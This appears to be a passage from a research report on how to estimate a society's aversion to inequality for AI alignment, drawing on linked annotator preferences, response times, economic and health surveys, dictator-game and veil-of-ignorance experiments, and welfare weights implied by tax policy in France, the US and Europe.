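Another way to get linked answers is to show each annotator three responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, conclude that three-way preferences can identify hidden types of annotator in a population but two-way comparisons can't. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that build on this by inferring the types and training a policy for each.

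In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming types. In their model, people's utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a covariance for each pair. They prove that infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates, but only one fits the choices people make among three responses.

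Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good on average. If people's utilities for them are independent, each response is the favourite of a third of the population. If A and B are so similar that anyone who likes one likes the other, C is the favourite of about half, and A and B share the rest. Every pairwise comparison is 50-50 in both cases. When someone chooses A from all three, the researcher learns that the same person prefers A to B and A to C, without having to track who answered.

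This result is unique only once a common scale is fixed and each person's average utility across the responses is set to zero. Setting the averages to zero removes the differences in starting position that reversed the ranking of (2, 7) and (3, 6). The result also makes the strong assumption that disagreement is normally distributed, whereas the two-answer theorem of Ge and colleagues allows a distribution of any shape but requires linear utility.

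### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to learn the average preference from one anonymous answer per person. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The drift rate is the difference in utility between the options. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model.

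In the 70-30 example, the minority would answer much faster than the majority, which lets the method give the minority's preferences the weight that can't be inferred from choices alone. The questions need only be varied enough to cover all the features, not to cover every direction. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which it estimates from the data.

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences pointed about 4 degrees away from the average of the individual estimates, compared with about 6 or 7 degrees for a Bradley-Terry fit. The gain is modest, and the task was simple. Comparing two long responses involves a lot of reading, and a cautious annotator who takes longer over every decision could look indifferent.

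The theorems show how to recover the average of annotators' preferences, but not their spread. Response times should contain some information about the spread too, because an indifferent population would answer slowly and a sharply divided one quickly, even if both split 50-50. Using response times to maximise Nash or risk-adjusted welfare would require a further method and proof.

### What datasets would have to record

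The easiest change is to keep a random code that links at least two answers from the same annotator. The code need not identify the person or link all their answers across the dataset. Some of the linked questions should be exact repeats, to measure noise, and others should vary the features independently, to show what people disagree about. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats for a small subset and single answers for the rest.

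Datasets should also keep individual answers rather than majority labels, and offer "no preference" as an option. If they record how strong each preference is, a few shared test questions could show whether annotators use the strength labels in the same way. Response times take almost no effort to log, but Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for aligning language models do not yet include them.

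None of these records would show how well off each person was to begin with. A designer who wants p to apply to people's overall welfare needs separate evidence, such as data on income or health.

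## What people choose in experiments and surveys

Economists who study attitudes to inequality avoid the problem of unknown starting positions by stating everyone's income or life expectancy in the question. They treat that figure as the person's utility and work out which level of inequality aversion, epsilon, would explain each answer. Since p is 1 − epsilon, their estimates convert directly to values of p. Their published medians range from a p of about 0.9 to below −27, and two differently worded questions can produce very different estimates for the same people.

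### Leaky buckets and wage scales

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Researchers have since asked people how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. If the richer person has ten times the poorer one's income, someone with an epsilon of 1 accepts losing up to 90 percent of the transfer, and someone with an epsilon of 0.5 accepts losing up to 68 percent.

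Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put such questions to students in Australia and Israel. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, give the median epsilon from that study as 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to a p of 0.8 to 0.9. At that level, a student would accept losing 21 to 37 percent of the money transferred from one person to another with a tenth of the income. A welfare function based on the Gini index, which is an ordered weighted average, generally fitted the students' answers better, so a power mean may be the wrong description of them. *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, a comment on the study, argues that the design forced students to answer as if they liked inequality.

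Pirttilä and Uusitalo surveyed the general public about realistic sums. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to 3,000 Finns, each of whom got one of four versions at random, and 45 percent replied. Respondents considered a plan to take 100 euros a month from high earners and give part of it to low earners, with the rest lost in the transfer. Average income in the top tenth was about four times that in the bottom tenth, so a plan that delivers 25 euros tests whether a respondent's p is above or below 0.

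| Euros delivered out of 100 | p tested | In favour | Against | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| 25 | 0 | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| 6 | −1 | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| 1.50 | −2 | 24% | 44% | 32% |

Opponents of the transfer outnumbered supporters in every version, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median epsilon below 0.5 (a p above 0.5). But the size of the leak made surprisingly little difference to the answers. Nearly a quarter of respondents would take 100 euros from one person to give another 1.50 euros. Many people probably reacted to the idea of the transfer and gave little thought to how much money it lost, so the median is weak evidence of the trade-off they would accept.

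The same people chose between two wage distributions. The first resembled actual Finnish wages, with 1,570 euros a month for a low earner, 2,340 for a middle earner and 3,480 for a high earner. In the version meant to test an epsilon of 3, the second paid 1,540, 2,580 and 4,340. The first was preferred by 58 percent and the second by 19 percent, which implies a median epsilon above 3 (a p below −2). This version probably tested an epsilon closer to 4, because the second distribution raised the median wage by 10 percent and the mean wage by more.

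Both questions were supposed to test the same epsilon for each respondent. Of the 669 people who took a side on both, 320 gave inconsistent answers. They rejected the transfer, which implies an epsilon below the tested value, but preferred the more equal wages, which implies one above it. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair pay but oppose unconditional transfers to those who don't work. It's also possible that the answers differed because respondents could read the loss directly in the transfer question but had to calculate it in the wage question. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that nobody is likely to find a universal measure of inequality aversion.

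Respondents' own position also affected their support for the transfer. About 40 percent of those who would receive the money supported it, compared with 10 percent of those who would pay. On wages, a respondent's own gain or loss had no significant effect. Beckman, Formby and colleagues (2004), in *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position*, found that people who knew their position largely ignored inefficiency and disliked gains to others, whether richer or poorer than themselves. Anyone fitting a p to such answers would mistake self-interest for a judgement about fairness.

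The Finnish answers were still informative, since both questions helped predict opinions on taxes and benefits, even after Pirttilä and Uusitalo controlled for income and political views.

### Years of healthy life

Health surveys usually place respondents outside the groups concerned and ask them to choose for the government. In Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, the poorest fifth of people could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Programme A added 3 years for the poorest and 7 for the richest, for totals of 65 and 81. Programme B at first added 8 years for the poorest and 3 for the richest. Over seven questions, the poorest group's gain under Programme B shrank while everything else stayed the same.

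The point where a respondent switches from B to A shows how many years of total health they would give up for equality, and hence their p.

| Years given up | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −2.86 |
| 2.5 | −4.36 |
| 3 | −6.43 |
| 3.5 | −9.95 |
| 4 | −∞ |

The English survey had 244 usable respondents. The median epsilon was 10.95 (p = −9.95), which gives a small health gain to the poorest fifth about 7 times the weight of the same gain to the richest fifth. The scale was so coarse that resampling the data never moved the median to a different row, so the 95 percent confidence interval contains only 10.95.

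In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (2026), Robson, Harlass and Brück asked 1,101 Dutch adults nearly the same questions in June 2025. The median epsilon was 5.36, equivalent to a p of −4.36, and the weight on a gain to the worse-off group was 2.6. The typical Dutch respondent gave up 2.5 years and the typical English one 3.5, and this one-year difference produces a large gap between the two medians. If the typical English respondent had given up another half a year, the English median p would have been minus infinity.

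An earlier English study by Dolan and Tsuchiya found an epsilon of 28.9, or a p of −27.9. The 2016 paper offers three possible reasons for the gap. Dolan and Tsuchiya did not show respondents a video encouraging them to think the choices through. They interviewed people face to face, which may have made people want to appear fair. They also offered half-year options, which allowed more extreme answers. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgments of health inequality aversion?*, add that studies of this kind typically describe unrealistically large reductions in inequality.

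Some answers are not consistent with any value of p. In the last Dutch question, Programme B led to (64, 77), which is worse for both groups than the (65, 81) from Programme A. Anyone who chose B accepted worse health for both groups in order to narrow the gap, which violates monotonicity. In England, 27 percent of respondents were willing to reduce the gap at the expense of the poorest fifth. Two Spanish surveys could not produce an estimate because the median respondent chose the equalising programme every time.

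The order of the questions could also exaggerate inequality aversion. Programme B looks best in the first question and gets worse from there, so a respondent who is slow to notice the change switches late and appears to care more about equality. This would resemble how language models stuck to the position their opening dilemmas suggested. Careless answering is common. Robson, Harlass and Brück excluded 629 of their 1,101 respondents for failing at least one check on comprehension, speed or consistency, and found fewer extreme answers among those who did well on the checks.

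The Dutch respondents then answered the same questions again, with the two groups labelled as the poorest and richest fifths. The median stayed the same. About 52 percent gave up as much as before, 31 percent gave up more and 18 percent gave up less. The researchers held each person's epsilon fixed and attributed any change to the weights, which is a practical way to separate p from a preference for a particular group. However, everyone answered about the anonymous groups first, so some people may have repeated their earlier answers.

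Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, avoided the coarse scale by asking 337 UK adults to divide a budget between three hypothetical people in repeated rounds. Each person's health was the resources they received times a multiplier that varied between rounds. Someone with a p of 0 gives everyone equal resources whatever the multipliers, while someone with a p below 0 gives more to people who benefit less. More than three quarters of participants gave more to people who benefited less, and nobody maximised total health. The median epsilon was 3.2, which corresponds to a p of −2.2.

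### Comparing estimates across goods

| Question | Who answered | Median epsilon | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, leaky bucket | Students in Australia and Israel | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Income, leaky bucket | Finnish adults | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Income, wage distributions | The same Finnish adults | above 3 | below −2 |
| Health, dividing a budget | UK adults | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Health, two programmes | Dutch adults | 5.36 | −4.36 |
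| Health, two programmes | English adults | 10.95 | −9.95 |
| Health, face-to-face interviews | English adults | 28.9 | −27.9 |

The weight on a gain to the worse-off depends on the gap between the groups as well as on epsilon, so the table does not show that people care far more about inequality in health than in wages. Healthy life expectancies of 62 and 74 differ by a ratio of only 1.19, so an epsilon of 5.36 produces a weight of just 2.6. In the Finnish question, the high earner makes 2.2 times as much as the low earner, and an epsilon of 3 produces a weight of about 11.

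The estimate of p also depends on where zero is set. If researchers counted only the years of healthy life beyond 50, the median Dutch answer would imply a p of about −0.6 instead of −4.36, but the weight on gains to the poorest fifth would rise only from 2.6 to 3.1. The weight at a stated pair of outcomes is therefore more useful than p for comparisons between goods.

When estimates are for the same good and use the same scale, though, the differences between them can change a decision. The English paper applies its estimate to two ways of reminding people about bowel cancer screening. Per 100,000 people, reminding everyone adds 4,000 quality-adjusted life years, and targeting the poorest areas adds 3,850. The targeted programme is better only if epsilon is above 8 (p below −7). Targeting is therefore better at the English median, while reminding everyone is better at the Dutch and UK medians.

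### Sharing money with a stranger

In a dictator game, one participant decides how much real money to keep and how much to pass to an anonymous stranger. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, varied the price of giving across 50 decisions for each of 76 Berkeley students. They fitted a constant-elasticity function, which is a weighted power mean of the participant's and the stranger's payoffs. Its exponent is p, so no conversion is needed.

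Experimenters can separate p from selfishness by varying the price of giving. In one decision, a participant might keep 40 tokens, give the other person 80, or choose any mix of the two. In another, the amounts are reversed. Participants who weight both people equally would choose as follows.

| p | Kept and passed when giving is cheap | Kept and passed when giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 80 | 80 and 0 |
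| 0 | 20 and 40 | 40 and 20 |
| −∞ | 26.7 and 26.7 | 26.7 and 26.7 |

If p is 0, the participant always spends half the budget on the stranger. If p is positive, they spend more on the stranger when giving is cheap, and if p is negative, they spend less when giving is cheap. A selfish person keeps everything at any price, so we can infer their weight but not their p.

Most of the 76 students chose consistently, with 54 scoring above 0.90 on an index where 1 means perfect consistency and random choices average 0.60. Fisman and colleagues estimated p for 45 students, after dropping the 20 who were perfectly selfish and those whose choices were too inconsistent. Two had a p of about 1, 22 fell between 0.1 and 0.9, five were close to 0, and 14 had moderately negative values. The remaining two came close to equalising payoffs every time.

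These values may not apply to choices between strangers, because one of the two payoffs belonged to the participant. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* reports a three-person version that separates trade-offs between oneself and others from trade-offs between other people. Participants also varied widely in how they traded off other people's payoffs.

Students may be unrepresentative. Epper (2024) reports that they are far less inequality-averse than the general population, and the same pattern appeared in nine further datasets. This difference would make estimates of p from students too high. Using students probably does not explain the low aversion in leaky-bucket studies, since the Finnish public gave similar answers to the leaky-bucket question.

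### Risk and inequality behind the veil

One way to keep self-interest out of the answers is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose between societies without knowing what position they will have. But these choices can reflect aversion to risk as well as to inequality. Someone who has an equal chance of belonging to either group and cares about nobody else will treat (4, 1) as a gamble between 4 and 1. If their relative risk aversion is 2, they will rank societies exactly as an impartial planner with an epsilon of 2 (a p of −1) would, even though they are indifferent to inequality.

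Experimenters can separate risk aversion from inequality aversion by offering the gamble to one person, with nobody else affected. A person who takes an even chance of 4 or 1 over a certain 2, but prefers the society (2, 2) to (4, 1), must care about something besides risk. Experimenters can also remove the risk by telling people exactly what they would earn in each society. Anyone who then accepts a lower income to live in the more equal society is averse to inequality itself.

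In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) measured Swedish students' aversion to risk and to inequality through choices between lotteries and between imagined societies. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, which would be a p between −2 and −1 if read as inequality aversion. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite the study's median inequality aversion as between 1 and 2, or a p between −1 and 0. Most participants were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society, so risk aversion alone does not explain their choices. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality, so it is hard to separate the two by comparing groups.

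In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 people played a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of unequal quality, with a bonus for each tree. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the total harvest by helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

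In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the next three they were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the charts of outcomes. Participants chose between only two principles, so their answers can at most show whether p is above or below a single value. None of the studies here asked people to trade a model's accuracy or helpfulness for one group against another, so there is no human estimate of p for model performance to compare with those for income and health.

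Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove the choices more than risk did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. That comparison probably overstates the role of fairness. Participants explained themselves after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they made out of caution, while attitude to risk was measured with a general questionnaire. The veil also affected choices in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots and so had nobody to treat unfairly, although some still mentioned fairness.

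Better evidence comes from an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, in which people behind the veil gave more priority to the worst-off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Participants faced risk themselves in both cases, so the difference suggests concern for others. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) also conclude in their review, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they have as a social planner. A p estimated behind the veil is therefore a poor substitute for one estimated from impartial judgements.

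### Disagreement and the pooled estimate

Individual answers vary widely, which a median does not show. In the English health survey, 51 percent of answers fitted a finite p below 1, 3 percent were strictly utilitarian, and 16 percent favoured the better-off, which requires a p above 1. No p fits the answers of another 27 percent. The usual alternative to a median is to fit one p to everybody's choices at once, which can give a very different number. In the UK health experiment, the median of the individual estimates was a p of −2.2, while fitting a single p to the pooled choices gave −0.4.

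A simplified version of that experiment shows how this can happen. Two people share a budget, and the same resources benefit one four times as much as the other. Three participants decide how much should go to the person who benefits less.

| Participant | p | Share for the person who benefits less |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 20% |
| Second | −2.2 | 72% |
| Third | −9 | 78% |
| Average share, and the p that fits it | −0.24 | 57% |

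In this example, the average p is −3.6 and the median is −2.2, but the average share fits a p of −0.24, which is not close to any participant's p. Lowering p from −2.2 to −9 hardly changes a participant's choices, whereas raising it to 0.5 changes them a lot. A fit to pooled choices therefore gives the least inequality-averse participants a strong influence.

Averaging individual values of p has the opposite bias, because one person at minus infinity makes the average minus infinity. Robson, Asaria and colleagues use the median for this reason. If the preference between two options switches only once as p rises, a majority also prefers the option favoured by the person with the median p. This can fail when the preference switches twice, as it does between (2, 2, 20) and (1, 10, 10). Among three voters whose p is 1, 0 and −1, the median voter prefers (1, 10, 10), but the other two prefer (2,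 2, 20).

The same can happen when a designer fits one p to every annotator's judgements, because disagreement about inequality then looks like random error. Estimating a separate p for each person requires more answers from each. The UK researchers collected 26,286 observations from 337 people.

### Should a majority set p?

Suppose option (4, 1) gives 4 to each member of a group that makes up three quarters of the population and 1 to everyone else, while (2, 2) gives everyone 2. If people vote for their own interest, (4, 1) wins. An analyst who mistook this vote for a judgement about fairness, and weighted the groups by size, would infer a p above −1.58. The objection to choosing p by majority vote is that the majority has a stake in the result, because p determines how much a minority counts when its interests conflict with everyone else's.

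Removing self-interest may not be enough to make people favour the worst-off. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that a large fraction of people reject the Pigou-Dalton principle that equalising transfers never lower welfare, and conclude that a majority will not necessarily support policies that give priority to the worst-off. Even if a majority sincerely rejects such priority, it is unclear why its view should settle what the minority is owed. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, Bognar (2012) questions an attempt by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve to use health care surveys as evidence against prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Weidinger and colleagues likewise accept that experiments cannot settle a normative question, but think the results can inform the answer.

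Their reply to the objection is to have people choose impartially, behind a veil that hides their own position. People who chose this way were more likely to stand by their choice later. In the second study, participants moved to a new field and said which principle they would now choose. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now be worse off under that choice, 66 percent of the veil group kept to it, compared with 30 percent of the others. This is some evidence that the veil produces considered views. It does not produce unanimity, so people who disagree are still bound by what the others choose.

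A second reply is to limit the range from which a majority may choose. The Pigou-Dalton principle rules out any p above 1, whatever a survey finds. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021) find in *Inequality aversion for climate policy* that a variety of ethical principles support positive inequality aversion, which means a p below 1. A lower limit on p could stop a tiny gain to one group from outweighing large gains to everyone else. If the designer moves any answer outside the range to the nearest limit and then takes the median, the limits change the result only when the original median falls outside the range. The limits would have to apply to a fixed utility scale, because the Dutch answers imply a p of −4.36 or −0.6 depending on where healthy years start to count.

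A third approach gives the choice to the people a decision affects. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes that people who will share resources should report both what they want and how much they dislike inequality. In its main example, each person's score is their own utility, minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead of them, minus β times the average amount by which others are behind them. The designer maximises the sum of these scores.

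Suppose two people both have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1. Under (4, 1), the better-off person scores 3.7 and the other 0.1, for a total of 3.8. Under (2, 2) the total is 4, so the equal option scores higher. Choosing it lowers total ordinary utility by 1 unit but gains 0.2 by the participants' own standard. When two people have the same α and β, this rule is an ordered weighted average, so it doesn't involve p. In this example, the worse-off person gets a weight of 0.7.

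Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss of ordinary utility grows at most in proportion to people's inequality aversion, however many people take part. But a single person's utility can fall by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants. People might also exaggerate their dislike of inequality to get a larger share, and the paper discusses designs that would encourage honest reports. The designer still chooses p = 1 at the next level by adding up the scores, so a few people with strong objections can lose to many who hardly mind.

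## What past policy decisions imply

People who answer surveys about inequality risk little or nothing, but governments decide how to distribute real money whenever they set taxes and benefits. Economists have therefore tried to work out which attitude to inequality would make the existing tax and benefit rules the best available. They call this the inverse-optimum method because it reverses the usual problem of finding the best tax system for a given welfare function.

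### From tax rates to a parameter

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied the method to French income taxes. They assume that the government has already chosen the tax system that maximises its welfare function. A researcher who accepts this assumption can estimate the inequality aversion behind a tax system in four steps:

1. Calculate the marginal tax rate at each income, which is the share of an extra euro of earnings that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits.
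2. Estimate how much people change their earnings when that rate changes.
3. Work out the welfare weight at each income, which is the value the government must place on an extra euro for someone there. The average weight is 1.
4. Fit a curve with one parameter to the weights.

The third step relies on a thought experiment in which the government takes one more euro from everyone who earns over 100,000 euros. People earning around 100,000 euros then keep less of any extra earnings, so some of them work less and pay less tax. If the government gains only 72 cents for each euro it takes, and does not want to raise or lower the tax, it must value a euro held by someone earning over 100,000 euros at 72 cents. It would raise the tax if it valued that euro less, and lower the tax if it valued it more.

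The average weight on people above a given income is

g = 1 − e × a × t / (1 − t)

where t is the marginal tax rate at that income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1 percent more of each extra euro. The number a compares how many people earn close to that income with how many earn more, and it is about 1.5 at the top of the American distribution. The table uses that value.

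| Top tax rate | Weight if e = 0.1 | Weight if e = 0.25 | Weight if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 42.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.63 | −0.35 |

The same tax rate can imply that the government values an extra dollar for the rich almost as much as one for anyone else, or not at all, depending on how strongly people respond to taxes.

For the fourth step, *Comparing Inequality Aversion across Countries When Labor Supply Responses Differ* (Bargain, Dolls and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a person's weight is proportional to 1 / income^γ, using income after taxes and benefits. If utility is simply income, γ equals epsilon, or 1 − p. At a γ of 0.25, someone with 40,000 euros has 71 percent of the weight of someone with 10,000.

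### France: negative weights at the top

Bourguignon and Spadaro used a 1995 survey of French households and tried two elasticities from the range found in earlier studies, 0.1 and 0.5. When they counted only income taxes and benefits, the weights were positive and fell as income rose, as they must if p is below 1. When they added health insurance contributions, which rise with income although the benefits do not, an elasticity of 0.5 gave negative weights for about the top 5 percent of single workers.

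A negative weight on a group means welfare would rise if that group lost money and nobody else received it. This violates the monotonicity axiom, so no power mean can produce it. A negative weight also means the group's tax rate is above the level that raises the most revenue. Cutting the group's taxes would leave the government with more money, and everyone could gain.

Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French authorities either put a negative weight on high earners' income or believed that people respond only weakly to taxes. With health contributions included, the weights stay positive as long as the elasticity of that response is below about 0.35. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a low enough elasticity makes the weights positive for any tax system. A researcher can therefore always explain negative weights by assuming that the government expected a small response,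 and no one can tell from the tax rates whether it did.

Negative weights also appear outside France. Bourguignon and Spadaro cite a 1984 study by Ahmad and Stern that found them in India's taxes on goods. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, report that the existing Dutch tax system and the proposals of Dutch political parties both imply negative weights on top earners unless the elasticity is small.

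### The United States: high weights at the top

Lockwood and Weinzierl found the opposite problem when they applied the method to American federal taxes from 1979 to 2010. With an elasticity of 0.3, the weight on the top 1 percent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Economists usually assume a far lower weight. For example, if weight is inversely proportional to income, the top 1 percent, who earned $1,364,000 on average in 2007, have 3.9 percent of the weight of a family with the median income of $52,700. At the same incomes, a weight of 60 percent implies a γ of only about 0.16, or a p of 0.84.

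The weights implied by US tax policy also changed abruptly. A 1986 reform cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 percent, and the weight on high earners was much higher in 1990 than in 1980. Americans may have become less averse to inequality in those years. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that Americans' values may instead have been stable, and that the old tax code may have implemented them badly.

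Lockwood and Weinzierl argue that at most two of the following can be true: tax policy reflects the public's values, the public has roughly the same beliefs about tax responses as economists do, and the public cares very little about extra income for the rich. Beliefs alone could explain the tax rates after 1986 only if the public thought the elasticity of taxable income was 1 or more, while the best estimates run from 0.12 to 0.40. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that the public thinks this.

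Lockwood and Weinzierl consider the evidence on whether politics is responsible inconclusive. Opinion polls seem to suggest that it is, since only about 35 percent of Americans think the political process reflects the interests of average citizens, and a steady majority tells Gallup that upper-income people pay too little tax. But when Lockwood and Weinzierl put Gallup's question to 200 people online, far fewer said "too little" if they had first seen how much federal income tax each fifth of households pays.

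In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) uses all American income tax returns for 2012 to estimate weights that fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to 0.65 at the top. He treats these weights as costs, which avoids the question of values. An extra dollar for low earners costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to claim more tax credits. An extra dollar for high earners costs about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more. By making taxes less progressive, the government could therefore give the rich about $1.77 for every dollar it took from the poor. These estimates are equally useful whether or not anyone intended the weights, so they are a safer result than any claim about what Americans value.

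### Weights that no single p can fit

Bargain and colleagues compared 17 European countries and the United States, using data on single people without children. Assuming people respond to taxes equally strongly everywhere, γ ranges from about 0.25 or less in the United States, Spain, Italy and Greece to about 3 in Denmark. The ranking of countries changes somewhat when each has its own elasticities. The weights behind these figures often don't resemble those of a power mean.

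| Country | Not working | Lowest-paid fifth of workers | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest-paid fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sweden | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Poland | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

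If p is below 1, the weights must fall steadily as income rises. In Germany and Sweden, however, the lowest-paid workers have a weight of about zero and the highest-paid have 0.6 or 0.7. A γ fitted to these weights mostly reflects the high weight on people without work and hides the low weight on the working poor.

These governments probably did not care less about cleaners than about surgeons. The cleaners' weights are low because people who took a badly paid job lost much of their benefits, which discouraged them from working. A government that knew this and cared about the working poor would have let them keep more. Bargain and colleagues point out that European policymakers may have underestimated the effect when they designed these benefits, since numerous official reports on it appeared only in the late 1990s. If the researchers assume that governments expected no effect on whether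 people work, γ falls and most of the differences between countries disappear. Much of the apparently strong concern for the worst-off may therefore reflect a mistake about how people respond to benefits.

Unequal political influence is another possible explanation. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, model the government's welfare function as a combination of different groups' views, weighted by political power, and estimate it from taxes and public debt. This is more realistic than assuming a single planner, but the estimated function reflects who has power as well as what people think is fair.

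Governments also follow rules of fairness unrelated to income. *Revealing Inequality Aversion from Tax Policy* notes that they set taxes using little of the information they hold about individuals, and treats this as a principle against discrimination. If a government refuses to tax people by height, for example, a researcher who overlooks this principle could wrongly infer that it lacks interest in redistribution.

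Bergstrom and Dodds (2026) prove in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions* that some set of weights typically makes a tax system look optimal, even in more realistic models where people respond to taxes in complicated ways. Finding such weights is therefore no evidence that anyone was maximising welfare. The weights in their simulations also changed substantially when the model allowed for property taxes, effects on wages, or people's failure to adjust fully to the tax rules.

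### Estimates from the income distribution alone

*Estimating the parameter of inequality aversion* takes a cruder approach, deriving epsilon from the shape of a country's income distribution rather than from tax rates or decisions. It applies the method to Poland from 1998 to 2015 and assumes that incomes follow a particular four-parameter curve. If epsilon is too high, people with incomes close to zero dominate the calculation so much that welfare is no longer defined. This sets an upper limit on epsilon, equal to 1 plus the product of two of the curve's shape parameters. The method takes the midpoint between 0 and this limit as the median decision maker's aversion to inequality. For example, if the product is 3, the limit is 4 and the estimate is 2.

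The upper limit is a property of the curve, and there is no reason to expect decision makers' attitudes to be spread evenly below it. The limit rises when fewer people have incomes near zero, so if economic growth lifted many Poles out of extreme poverty, the estimate of Poland's aversion to inequality could rise even if nobody had changed their mind. These estimates can summarise an income distribution but are not evidence about anyone's values.

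### Official uses in 2026

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Companies may send it a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how a treatment would affect the health of richer and poorer groups. In its *Support document* (2025), NICE tells companies not to apply inequality aversion weights in these analyses. Healthcare Economist (2025) quotes NICE as saying that the evidence for such weights is not robust enough. According to the same article, the most commonly used epsilon is 11, which comes from the English health survey.

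Suppose a new drug adds 100 years of healthy life, 30 of them in the most deprived fifth of the population, 10 in the least deprived fifth and 20 in each of the other fifths. To pay for it, the health service cuts other care that would have provided 100 years, spread equally across the fifths. The total is unchanged, but the most deprived fifth gains 10 years and the least deprived loses 10. With an epsilon of 11, the drug would be clearly worthwhile. Under NICE's rules, the committee sees the gains and losses for each fifth and judges for itself whether they justify a higher price.

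NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, identifies only two such cases since the rules changed in May 2025. The committee agreed that a possible reduction in health inequality could affect the price it would accept for a cervical cancer drug, but concluded that a biliary cancer drug would have a negligible effect on inequality.

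The UK Treasury has an official figure for how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, but uses it to compare benefits now with benefits to future people, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that this figure, the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, is 1.0, and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.0, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* include a section on how to choose the elasticity. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that the Treasury published a shorter version of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, in February 2026.

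The same figure can produce distributional weights, which count a pound for a poor household more than a pound for a rich one. At 1.0, a household with half the median income gets twice the median household's weight, and at 1.5 it gets 2.8 times. But these weights don't reflect any concern for equality of well-being, since a utilitarian with a p of 1 would also use them because poor people benefit more from an extra pound. The epsilon from the English health survey does measure concern for equality, provided that a year of healthy life is worth the same to everyone.

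The γ that researchers infer from taxes reflects both how quickly extra income loses value and how much the government cares about inequality in welfare. If extra income loses value at the Treasury's rate, a utilitarian government's taxes would imply a γ of 1. The American estimate of about 0.25 would then suggest less concern for the poor than a utilitarian has. If utility is simply income, the same estimate suggests mild inequality aversion.

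### Imitating a good decision maker

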